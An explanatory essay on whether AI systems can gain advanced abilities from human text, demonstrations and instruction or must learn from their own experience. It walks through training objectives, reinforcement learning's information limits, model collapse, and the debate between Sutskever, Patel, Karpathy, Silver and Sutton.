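# Can machines learn what they need from human text and instruction, or must they learn from experience?

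## Four ways a machine can acquire an ability

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data, so no programmer has to write out every step. Its best-known products today are large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs improve. Most of the training data has so far come from people, as books, web pages, computer code and worked answers. Some researchers expect models to get even advanced abilities, such as doing original research, largely from what people have written and shown. Others think a machine has to act, see what follows and learn from it.

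A machine can acquire an ability from four sources. Text is writing on any subject. A demonstration is a record of a person or system, called the demonstrator, doing the task. Explicit instruction means rules, manuals or procedures, in words or code, for the system to follow. Experience is data the system produces by acting in an environment and observing the result. "Human data" commonly means anything people produce that developers train on, including text, recordings, demonstrations and ratings of a model's answers.

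### One board game, learned four ways

Achi is a board game from Ghana that is little known elsewhere. The board has nine points in three rows of three, with lines along the rows, the columns and the two diagonals. In one common version, two players take turns placing four pieces each, then take turns sliding a piece into the one empty point. The first to get three in a row wins. A machine could learn the game from books about it, from recorded games, from the rulebook, or by playing.

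Books come first because language models start with text. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual next token and $\theta$ are the model's weights. Suppose a book on Achi has the sentence "The most valuable point is the centre" (the only point with a line to all the others). If the model gives "centre" a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over trillions of such predictions. The loss doesn't measure whether the model wins at Achi, so any skill at the game is a by-product of predicting sentences about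 it. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

Recorded games call for imitation learning, which trains a system to act as a demonstrator did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the loss is the same one, applied to actions:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The board position $s_t$ replaces the preceding text, and the demonstrator's move $a_t$ replaces the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model the two losses are nearly the same, since its only actions are tokens and a written game record is already text.

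The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts how Li and colleagues trained a small language model in 2023 on millions of move lists, with no rules and no description of the board. At its best, the model produced legal moves 99.99% of the time. To check for memorisation, they retrained it without a quarter of the game tree, and its moves were still almost always legal. Legal moves are not necessarily good ones, however, and the games behind the 99.99% figure consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no skill to copy. Behaviour cloning also has the weakness that small errors can lead the copier into positions its demonstrator never reached.

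A programmer can turn a rulebook into code by hand, or a user can put it into the input of a trained model, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model then computes the probability of each move given both the rules and the position. Researchers call this use of new information in the input in-context learning. Language models can also write the code. *Boardwalk* (2025) tested whether three of them could turn rules in ordinary language into Python versions of 12 board games that were playable and followed the rules. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to 360 playable environments built from Wikipedia's descriptions of games, including Achi. A rulebook defines which moves are legal and what counts as a win, but contains almost nothing on how to play well. Once the rules are running as code, however, a machine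 can practise the game.

Practice is the business of reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error. The learner tries to maximise its expected total reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

One game played with the current policy is $\tau$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. In Achi the reward might be zero until the end, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The policy-gradient method improves the policy by following the slope of this quantity, which fits on one line:

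$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

In words, the learner plays a game, then makes its moves more likely if the total reward $R$ was good and less likely if it was bad. The logarithm is the same as in behaviour cloning, but the learner now chooses the moves itself, which makes the data "on-policy", and the outcome determines how strongly each move counts and in which direction. If the opponent is a copy of the learner, the method is called self-play.

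Experience of this sort yields little information for the amount of work it takes. A won or lost game carries at most one bit, however many moves it took. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares this kind of learning with next-token prediction in language models. Each token, picked from about 100,000, can convey some 16 bits early in training and perhaps 3 once the model predicts well. A hard reasoning problem marked right or wrong gives at most one bit, after the model has generated 10,000 tokens or more of reasoning. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the essay adds that bits differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment matters little, while success or failure at the task nearly always matters.

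### How a language model of 2026 combines them

Developers of current models use all four sources, and some publish their training methods in detail. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The largest learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. This stage, called pretraining, gave it most of its knowledge and took most of the computing power. It then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective material, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of software agents carrying out tasks.

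About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that other models generated them, partly by rewriting existing text. Developers differ on how much such text adds. For its model *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek filtered out model-generated text that mostly rephrases what the corpus already contains, regarding it as hidden duplication.

A base model continues text well but follows requests poorly. Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the result as a policy that imitates ideal responses written by humans, which makes the method behaviour cloning. The same work notes that politeness, tone and harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer, which limits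 the method.

People can still compare answers in such cases, and RL on human preferences builds on that. In the standard pipeline, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The language model then practises against the reward model's scores. Most versions subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model:

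$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

The first term is the expected reward $r$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. This stage is a hybrid because the model learns by trial and error from its own answers, but the reward comes from human judgement.

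A reward is verifiable if a program can check the result, for example by running a proof checker or a test suite. Training on such rewards doesn't require human judges. *SWE-Critix* (2026) is a simple example with the same objective as above. It trains a model to predict whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests, with a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A small part of the training data included written-out reasoning to imitate. The other 91.3% had only test results, which were enough for RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, says developers using verifiable rewards often skip preference tuning.

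*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows how these methods can be combined in a large model. Its developers first trained separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each by fine-tuning and then RL. Rules or test cases scored the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, a version of the model graded answers against a written rubric, with only a small set of human annotations. A single model then learned from all the specialists by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In the on-policy form used here, the single model wrote its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards the specialists'. The order of fine-tuning and RL can vary. The K2 Team trained five specialists by RL, merged their weights directly, and fine-tuned on demonstrations last to repair the remaining gaps.

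The proportions also vary, though pretraining has dominated in the open recipes that give figures. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimate that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to make. About 47 were spent on predicting text and 9 on everything afterwards, including repeated runs of fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL. For the largest K2-Horizon model, RL took 4.7 days and the final fine-tuning took 8.6. These are calendar days and only a rough guide to how much each stage contributes. The Olmo team also released a variant that went straight from base model to RL, without separate fine-tuning on demonstrations, so that others could study how much RL depends on the text the model was trained on before it.

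Closed models are trained in the same broad way, as far as their makers disclose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining on internet text, other datasets and synthetic data, then further training, with paid workers choosing between answers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists preference data for RL, but gives no figure for the amount of RL.

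When training ends, the model's weights stop changing. A user can still teach it the board game Achi in conversation by pasting in the rules and pointing out its mistakes, and it may well play better by the tenth game. That improvement depends on the text of the conversation, so it is lost when the conversation ends unless the surrounding software saves notes and feeds them back in. Lessons from use can also reach the weights of a later model, more slowly, because Anthropic may train on users' chats and coding sessions if the users allow it. Continual learning would differ from both, because the system would keep improving from its own ongoing experience during use. DeepSeek-V4's developers mention online learning, which is closely related, as a future paradigm.

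### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether human data are "enough" can mean asking how good a system can become. If every recorded game of Achi comes from mediocre players, can a system that learns from those records play better than they did? In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton doubt that imitation alone can take a system past human ability in many important fields. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay makes the weaker prediction that progress will slow near the top of the human range, where a model can no longer copy people's best techniques. It allows that models already surpass people at certain tasks.

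A separate question is whether some knowledge is missing from the data altogether. Nobody may have it yet, as with future theorems and technologies. Or people may have it but not have put it into words, perhaps because they can't. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, and the standard example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. A system could outperform all its demonstrators at the tasks they recorded and still lack either kind of knowledge.

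The remaining question is whether a machine trained on human data can copy a person's ability to learn, or only the skills the person had at the time. A collection of an expert's games shows what the expert could do then, but the expert could also improve, and would have adjusted to an opponent with a strange new style. Playing well doesn't show that a machine has this ability. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by self-play, plays its matches with fixed weights and learns nothing from them, while a child who heard the rules of Achi a minute ago plays badly but improves with every game. Silver and Sutton raise the same issue when they complain that little or nothing carries over from one episode to the next in today's language models.

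Researchers and philosophers have taken three positions on these questions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that human text can supply most of what is needed, because predicting it well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. Silver and Sutton hold that advanced abilities must come mostly from a system's own experience, although they add that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since other people are part of what a learner experiences. The philosophers Michael Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus held that some of what skilled people know cannot be written down.

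## The view that human text supplies most of what is needed

People who expect a lot from text disagree about how far it can take a model. The strong view is that a model could surpass human ability just by getting better at predicting what people write. The moderate view is that text gives a model a broad foundation, and reinforcement learning then builds the advanced abilities.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

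Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the strong version of this view in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that models trained on next-token prediction could match people but not surpass them. Sutskever replied that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model that predicts their sentences well enough must have learned a good deal about them.

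A month later Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. To write a line, someone can pick 83 and 97, multiply them and put the product, 8,051, first. A model that predicts the line from left to right gets 8,051 before the factors. To give "83" a high probability, it must either factor 8,051 or have memorised the line. For primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it. But a model that could do it would have a lower loss, even though the list's author only had to multiply.

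Some ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model has to predict it without running one. An essayist may revise for days, while the model makes one pass through its layers for each token. Even a writer's mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because predicting them requires knowing the writer well enough to guess which mistake comes next. Yudkowsky concludes that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.

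Several readers accepted that conclusion but objected to one step in his argument, that the model's task is mathematically certain to be harder than being a human. They complained that he was comparing perfect prediction with the performance of actual people. Being human has no top score either, because a cleverer person does better at it. According to one reviewer, Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to the weaker claim that human ability isn't enough to solve the prediction task. This claim is enough to refute the common argument that models must stop at human level because humans wrote the data, but it gives no reason to think that any particular network will get further. The loss is an average over trillions of tokens, very few of which depend on factoring large numbers or predicting the result of an experiment, and a network can lower it a lot by getting better at predicting everyday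 sentences.

A second difficulty is that a good predictor of mediocre writers produces mediocre writing. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. Someone still has to get the model to stop reproducing the writers' errors. Sutskever suggested asking it what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he conjectured that a strong enough network could extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". A later chess model outplayed the people whose games it had copied, but it may have done so by averaging away their blunders rather than by extrapolating.

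In the same interview, Sutskever expected prediction to go very far but thought it probably wouldn't be the final form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. In November 2025, in a second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he stressed that models generalise much worse than people. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

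### Why reinforcement learning needs a starting point

Patel defends the moderate version in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), written after Sutton told him that text is the wrong place even to start. Patel points out that models trained with RL have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole working applications. Their training rewarded them for correct answers rather than for resembling something a person would say. But he thinks nobody could have trained a model to do these things by RL from scratch.

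The arithmetic is on his side. Suppose that a problem has one correct answer, ten tokens long, and that an untrained model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, about the size of GPT-3's. Its chance of success on one attempt is

$$\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-47}$$

At a billion attempts a second, the average wait for a success would be more than $10^{20}$ times the age of the universe. Real problems usually allow several phrasings of the answer, but far too few to shorten that wait meaningfully. Until the first success, every reward is zero, and because the policy gradient multiplies each update by the reward, the weights don't change. But a pretrained model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts, and RL can then make whatever led to that success more likely.

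Patel goes further and calls imitation learning a form of RL in which each episode lasts one token. That is nearly right, and the exception is instructive. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and let it earn a reward of 1 for producing that token and 0 for any other. Its expected reward is then $p$, and RL changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

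Ordinary training on text follows $\nabla \log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right token. RL pushes the model in the same direction, but its signal is weaker by the factor $p$. RL gets half the signal if that probability is one half, and a fifty-thousandth if the model is guessing among 50,000 tokens. The text contains the right answer, whereas a model trained by RL first has to produce it by chance. In another post, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel estimates that an untrained model would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of producing one correct token at least once.

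In *AGI is still a decade away*, his October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, recalls trying to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse in a project called Universe. The agent pressed keys and clicked at random, hardly ever earned a reward, and so learned nothing. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and these agents do learn. Computers and networks have also improved enormously since then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model, but Karpathy attributes Universe's failure to the lack of a language model.

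Karpathy generalises the point in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), arguing that animals don't start from nothing. He is replying to Sutton, who takes animals as proof that a learner can start from experience alone. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and it couldn't have learned this by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward. Evolution supplied most of the skill. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to get billions of weights into a state from which RL can start. He calls the resulting systems ghosts because they are imperfect replicas of what people have written and only distantly like animals.

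Patel questioned the comparison because human DNA comes to about three gigabytes, far too little to specify the connections of a brain. Evolution therefore seems to have passed on a way of learning rather than a body of knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining provides both. As a network absorbs facts, it also picks up general procedures from patterns in the text, including the ability to learn from its context. He suspects that the facts are partly a hindrance, because models rely on them and do badly when a task departs from anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". If he is right, human text is valuable more for the practice in reasoning that models get from predicting it than for the facts it contains.

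### How much a model can learn from each token

RL is inefficient even from a good starting point. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that each token of text provides about 3 bits of information, while a graded attempt at a problem provides at most 1 bit in total. RL therefore gets less information per token as attempts get longer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a school mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000, so each yielded less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord also considers software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 model completed half the time. He guesses that o3 produced about a million tokens for each one. Training on such tasks would yield less than 1 bit per million tokens, and longer tasks would yield even less.

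The AI researcher Beren Millidge notes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, which takes much more computing time than processing existing text. Ord's figures leave out this extra time.

One bit per attempt is also the best case. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the information in the result is

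$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This comes to 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and to 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. Patel assumes, in a post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, that each tenfold gain in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing. On that assumption, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 attempts gets almost no information from each result for most of its training. RL becomes informative only in a short stage at the end, when the model is already fairly good. Text is valuable to RL largely because it lets training begin near that stage.

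Because these numbers are only ceilings, Ord checks whether models take in that much from text. He assumes that GPT-4 has about a trillion weights and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, which gives it room to store roughly 3 bits per token. The result depends heavily on the model. Patel did the same calculation for a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, and got 0.07 bits per token. That is still 700 times the ceiling for RL with attempts of 10,000 tokens, so Ord's conclusion holds by a smaller margin if the model uses a fair part of its storage.

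Developers can also raise the ceiling on how much a model learns from each RL attempt. Ord mentions rewards for partial success but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Sutskever has more hope for value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends, and a model that notices after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless could likewise learn from it immediately. He thinks value functions would make RL faster but wouldn't make anything new possible.

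If RL supplies so little information, its success needs explaining. Ord's best guess is that RL builds deep skill at narrow tasks, while text gives a model broad abilities. DeepMind's game-playing systems reached superhuman strength at single games, but training its Atari system on one game usually made it harder to learn another, and its Go champion couldn't play noughts and crosses. Text covers everything people have written about, so a gain in one subject tended to come with unplanned gains in others. Users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that the developers hadn't known about. Ord hypothesizes that such surprises will become rarer as RL takes up more of training.

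Another explanation fits the moderate view even better. Pretraining may already have given the model many ways to approach a problem, so that RL only has to pick out those that work. Picking one method out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, which a few dozen attempts graded right or wrong could supply. On this account, RL looks powerful because the model had already learned most of what it needed from text. Researchers have tested the idea by giving base models many attempts at each problem, but the results are disputed.

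Developers' spending gives some support to Ord. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes an industry of companies that build RL environments for particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He quotes Millidge's remark that companies have spent billions of dollars on doctors, scientists and other experts who write questions and worked answers for the abilities a model lacks. If training on a few skills carried over widely, most of this would be unnecessary. Patel grants that it makes sense to train a model once to use common tools instead of leaving each copy to learn on the job. But he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company, or even to one day, which nobody can build in beforehand.

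This spending also complicates the case for text. If models had got most of what they needed from the internet, they wouldn't need thousands of experts to write down the rest. The experts' answers are still human data, so the moderate view still holds, but it now depends on text that people write to order, one field at a time. Patel suspects in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) that recent progress comes more from wider and better data of this kind than from models learning more from each example.

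### Whether the text will run out

In 2023 Sutskever told Patel that there was "still lots to go" but that the data would run out one day. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 he spoke of "peak data" and, as The Decoder reported, said that "we have but one internet". He compared training data to fossil fuels. Patel likes the comparison because, he writes, nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, and using coal and oil in between didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. A finite supply of text may likewise be enough to get models to the point where they can learn by other means.

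In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up high-quality text before 2026. When they revised *Will we run out of data?* in 2024, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for several passes over the same material, and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

The earlier forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for models whose developers publish their training details. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 17 trillion tokens in total, about 6% of the estimated stock. Yet its developers relied heavily on synthetic text instead of taking more from the web. This suggests useful text runs short well before text in general does, which agrees with Sutskever's remark that developers want tokens "speaking about smarter things". The companies with the strongest closed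 models don't publish exact totals, so outsiders can't tell how close those companies are to the limit.

### Training on text that models wrote

If models can write their own training text, the limit may not matter. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known reason to doubt this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. Each generation inherited the errors of the one before and added its own, a decline they named model collapse. Rare material disappeared first, and by the ninth generation the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

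Sampling alone can cause it, even without any errors in learning. Suppose that one sentence in a million mentions the board game Achi, and that a model has learned the frequencies perfectly. If it writes a million new sentences, the chance that none of them mentions Achi is

$$\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{10^6} \approx 0.37$$

In that case a model trained only on the new sentences never meets the game, and neither does any of its successors.

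The result depends on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, quality fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested a more realistic arrangement in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), keeping all the original data and adding each generation's output to it. Language models trained this way didn't collapse, whereas models trained only on the latest output got steadily worse. The team also proved that, in a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the first model's error if the data accumulate.

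Developers in 2026 work much more like the second team than the first. They keep human text, and much of their synthetic data is rewritten human documents, so each rewritten passage has a source outside the model. But avoiding collapse doesn't mean that the new text teaches a model anything. Rewriting a page can make its facts easier to learn by stating them in more ways, but it can't reliably add facts that were in neither the original nor the model that rewrote it. DeepSeek's decision to filter out text that mostly rephrases its existing corpus fits that reasoning.

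Synthetic text can add more if something other than a model checks it. A model might write a thousand attempted proofs, of which a proof checker accepts ten. Those ten can go into the next model's training data even if no person has ever written them. The next model learns from them as it does from any other text, but the information about which proofs are valid came from trying them out, so the supply of text grows in this case because a machine has learned from experience.

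## The view that advanced abilities must come from experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver expect most future progress to come from machines that try things out and learn from the results, as with the checked proofs. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner. Silver led the DeepMind team whose program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

### The bitter lesson

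The case for this view begins with the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds the same sequence several times in 70 years of research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which improves for a while and then stops improving. Then a more general method overtakes it by using far more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. Sutton thinks two kinds of method can use almost any amount of computing power: search, which tries many possibilities, and learning.

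In chess, most researchers had tried to encode what strong players understand about the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when the successful programs combined search with learning from self-play. Statistical models outperformed speech recognisers built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and neural networks outperformed hand-designed methods in computer vision. Sutton concludes that developers should want agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

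People disagree about whether language models fit this history. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* counts every neural network, including large language models, as an example of the lesson. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said language models succeeded because they could absorb the whole internet with ever more computing. But the internet is finite, he said, so their dependence on human knowledge will probably hold them back eventually.

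His own examples don't fully support that prediction. The winning speech and vision systems learned from recordings and images that people had collected. They replaced hand-coded knowledge, not human data. The 1997 chess machine hardly learned at all. Only the Go example shows a system improving through its own play, so the history supports learning over hand-coding better than it supports experience over human data.

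### What human data cannot supply

Silver and Sutton argue more directly against relying on human data in their April 2025 essay. They point out that this data doesn't include theorems nobody has proved or technologies nobody has invented. They also think that strong models have used up most of the data that could improve them, or soon will.

Developers can generate more training data, but Silver and Sutton expect a model to outgrow any fixed method of generating it. A program that makes up arithmetic exercises, for example, helps a weak model only until it gets them all right. Experience doesn't stop being useful in this way. A chess program that plays against copies of itself meets a stronger opponent each time it improves.

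Silver and Sutton see another limit in the way people reward models. A human rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, as an expert might mark a cake recipe after only reading it. If the recipe is odd but delicious, the expert may mark it down, and the model learns to avoid recipes like it. The recipe might get a higher mark if someone baked the cake and reported how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call a reward based on such a report grounded, because it measures a consequence of what the agent did. They think an agent needs grounded rewards to find strategies that its raters would undervalue.

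The person who tastes the cake is still giving human feedback, and Silver and Sutton allow for this. In a footnote to their essay, they say that a dog learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience. They object to human judgement that comes before the consequences, so their objection would not apply to ratings that users give after trying a model's advice.

Silver and Sutton add that a system trained to think like people will inherit people's mistakes. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits living in things. One trained 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one trained 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these ways of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton write that an agent becomes "an echo chamber of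 existing human knowledge" without testing its ideas against the world in this way.

This shows that somebody has to run experiments, but not that the learner has to. A model could propose an experiment, and people could carry it out and give the model the result as text. Physicists learn about most experiments by reading, too. The written record can also contain evidence against a theory long before anyone makes sense of the evidence. Astronomers documented a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain, and Einstein explained it more than fifty years later.

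### An agent that never stops learning

Silver and Sutton describe a health and fitness assistant that would differ from a present-day chatbot in four ways. Its experience would be one long stream, in which it followed a user's sleep, exercise and diet for months and revised its advice. It would observe and act through more than conversation, for example by reading data from a watch. A scientific agent might similarly operate a telescope or a robotic arm. The assistant's rewards would come from measurements such as resting heart rate. And it wouldn't have to reason in human language, which they think is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought.

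One way to tie an assistant's reasoning to the world is to have it learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. Before recommending a gym, the assistant could predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change. If the prediction turned out wrong, the assistant would correct the model.

Someone still has to decide which measurements matter. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to translate a goal such as "improve my fitness" into a combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would change when the user is dissatisfied with the results. In this way, a small amount of human data would guide a large amount of learning from the world.

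Their essay also explains why the field moved away from experience. Reinforcement learning had mastered backgammon, Go, StarCraft and many other tasks, but each came with a simulator and a precisely defined reward, which most real problems lack. Human text gave models a breadth that the game-playing systems never had. Silver and Sutton believe that agents can now combine this breadth with discovery, because they can operate computers and draw rewards from almost anything that people measure. But a chess program can play millions of games in a day, while a health assistant has to wait months to find out whether its advice worked. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this delay, giving drug trials as an example, and suggest that it may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

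### Learning before the reward arrives

In September 2025 Sutton defended his position in a long argument with Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. One problem they discussed was how anyone could learn from a reward as distant as the sale of a start-up ten years after its founding. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he introduced in 1988. The learner keeps a value function $V(s)$, which estimates the total future reward from situation $s$. After each step it compares the new estimate with the old one:

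$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is any reward received on that step, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Suppose a chess player thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, captures a piece and now thinks it has a 70% chance. With a reward of 1 for a win and $\gamma = 1$, $\delta$ is 0.2. The player can immediately become more likely to make that capture in similar positions. A founder who signs a first big customer can learn from it in the same way.

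The method needs information from outcomes, since its value function has to learn from finished games what a captured piece is worth. Patel therefore asked whether the method could take in enough information to explain how a new employee learns everything about a company and its clients. Sutton replied that reward is only a small part of what an agent learns from, because the agent also learns a model of the world from everything it senses as it does things and sees what happens.

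This is a good reply to Ord's calculation that a graded attempt provides at most one bit, because Ord counted only the reward. It also brings the sides closer, since predicting the next observation is much the same kind of learning as predicting the next token. The two sides still disagree about whether it matters that the observations result from the learner's own actions.

### Whether a text predictor has a goal or a model of the world

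Patel suggested that predicting trillions of words of internet text requires building a model of the world. Sutton answered that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. When Patel objected that a model can easily describe how a user is likely to respond, Sutton said that this was not a prediction in any substantial sense, because the model wouldn't be surprised if the user did something else and wouldn't change as a result.

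Sutton's complaint that language models don't change in response to surprises is not quite right during pretraining. Text records events as well as opinions, so a model that reads the description of an experiment and predicts the wrong result has a high loss, and training changes its weights. It cannot, however, choose which experiment comes next. The complaint fits a finished model better, because its weights stay fixed however surprising a conversation is. Patel pointed out that such a model can still notice halfway through a maths problem that its approach is failing and try another. That is a change in response to what happened, though a temporary one.

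Sutton and Patel also disagreed about goals. Sutton defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he argued that predicting the next token isn't a goal because it has no effect on the world. Without a goal, he said, there is no right thing to say. He therefore rejected Patel's suggestion that text gives a model a useful "prior", or set of initial beliefs, that reinforcement learning can then improve. He said a prior has to be a belief about some truth, and a text predictor has no truth to check it against.

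Patel replied that the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad do have the goal of solving the problem. Sutton accepted this for mathematics but said that the physical world is different, because its consequences have to be learned and can't be calculated from assumptions. This concession weakens his objection to priors. A pretrained model that solves one problem in a hundred gives reinforcement learning some correct solutions to reward, whether or not what the model learned beforehand counts as knowledge. The same is true of programming, and Silver and Sutton had themselves named agents that run code and observe the result as part of the move towards experience.

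Sutton made a related objection in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate what it produces. This is a serious problem when nothing outside the model can judge the output, but in the fields where reinforcement learning has helped language models most, a proof checker or a test suite evaluates it.

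When Patel pressed him on why developers shouldn't start from a language model, Sutton said that starting with human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle, but in practice it had always turned out badly. He speculated that people become attached to the human-knowledge approach and then lose to those who use more scalable methods. This is a prediction about researchers' habits, so a text-trained model could still be a good place to start. In the later Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton's former student Khurram Javed was willing to accept any amount of pretraining. He said the big disagreement was that developers don't let models keep learning afterwards.

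### Whether children learn by copying

Patel thought that children obviously learn by imitation, since they watch people and try to say the same words. Sutton denied this, because he sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes about with nobody showing them which movements to make. A child may want to reproduce a sound, but it hears only the sound and has to discover the muscle movements for itself. Javed took this further in the Sequoia Capital interview, saying that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would expect a different sound, because his body is different.

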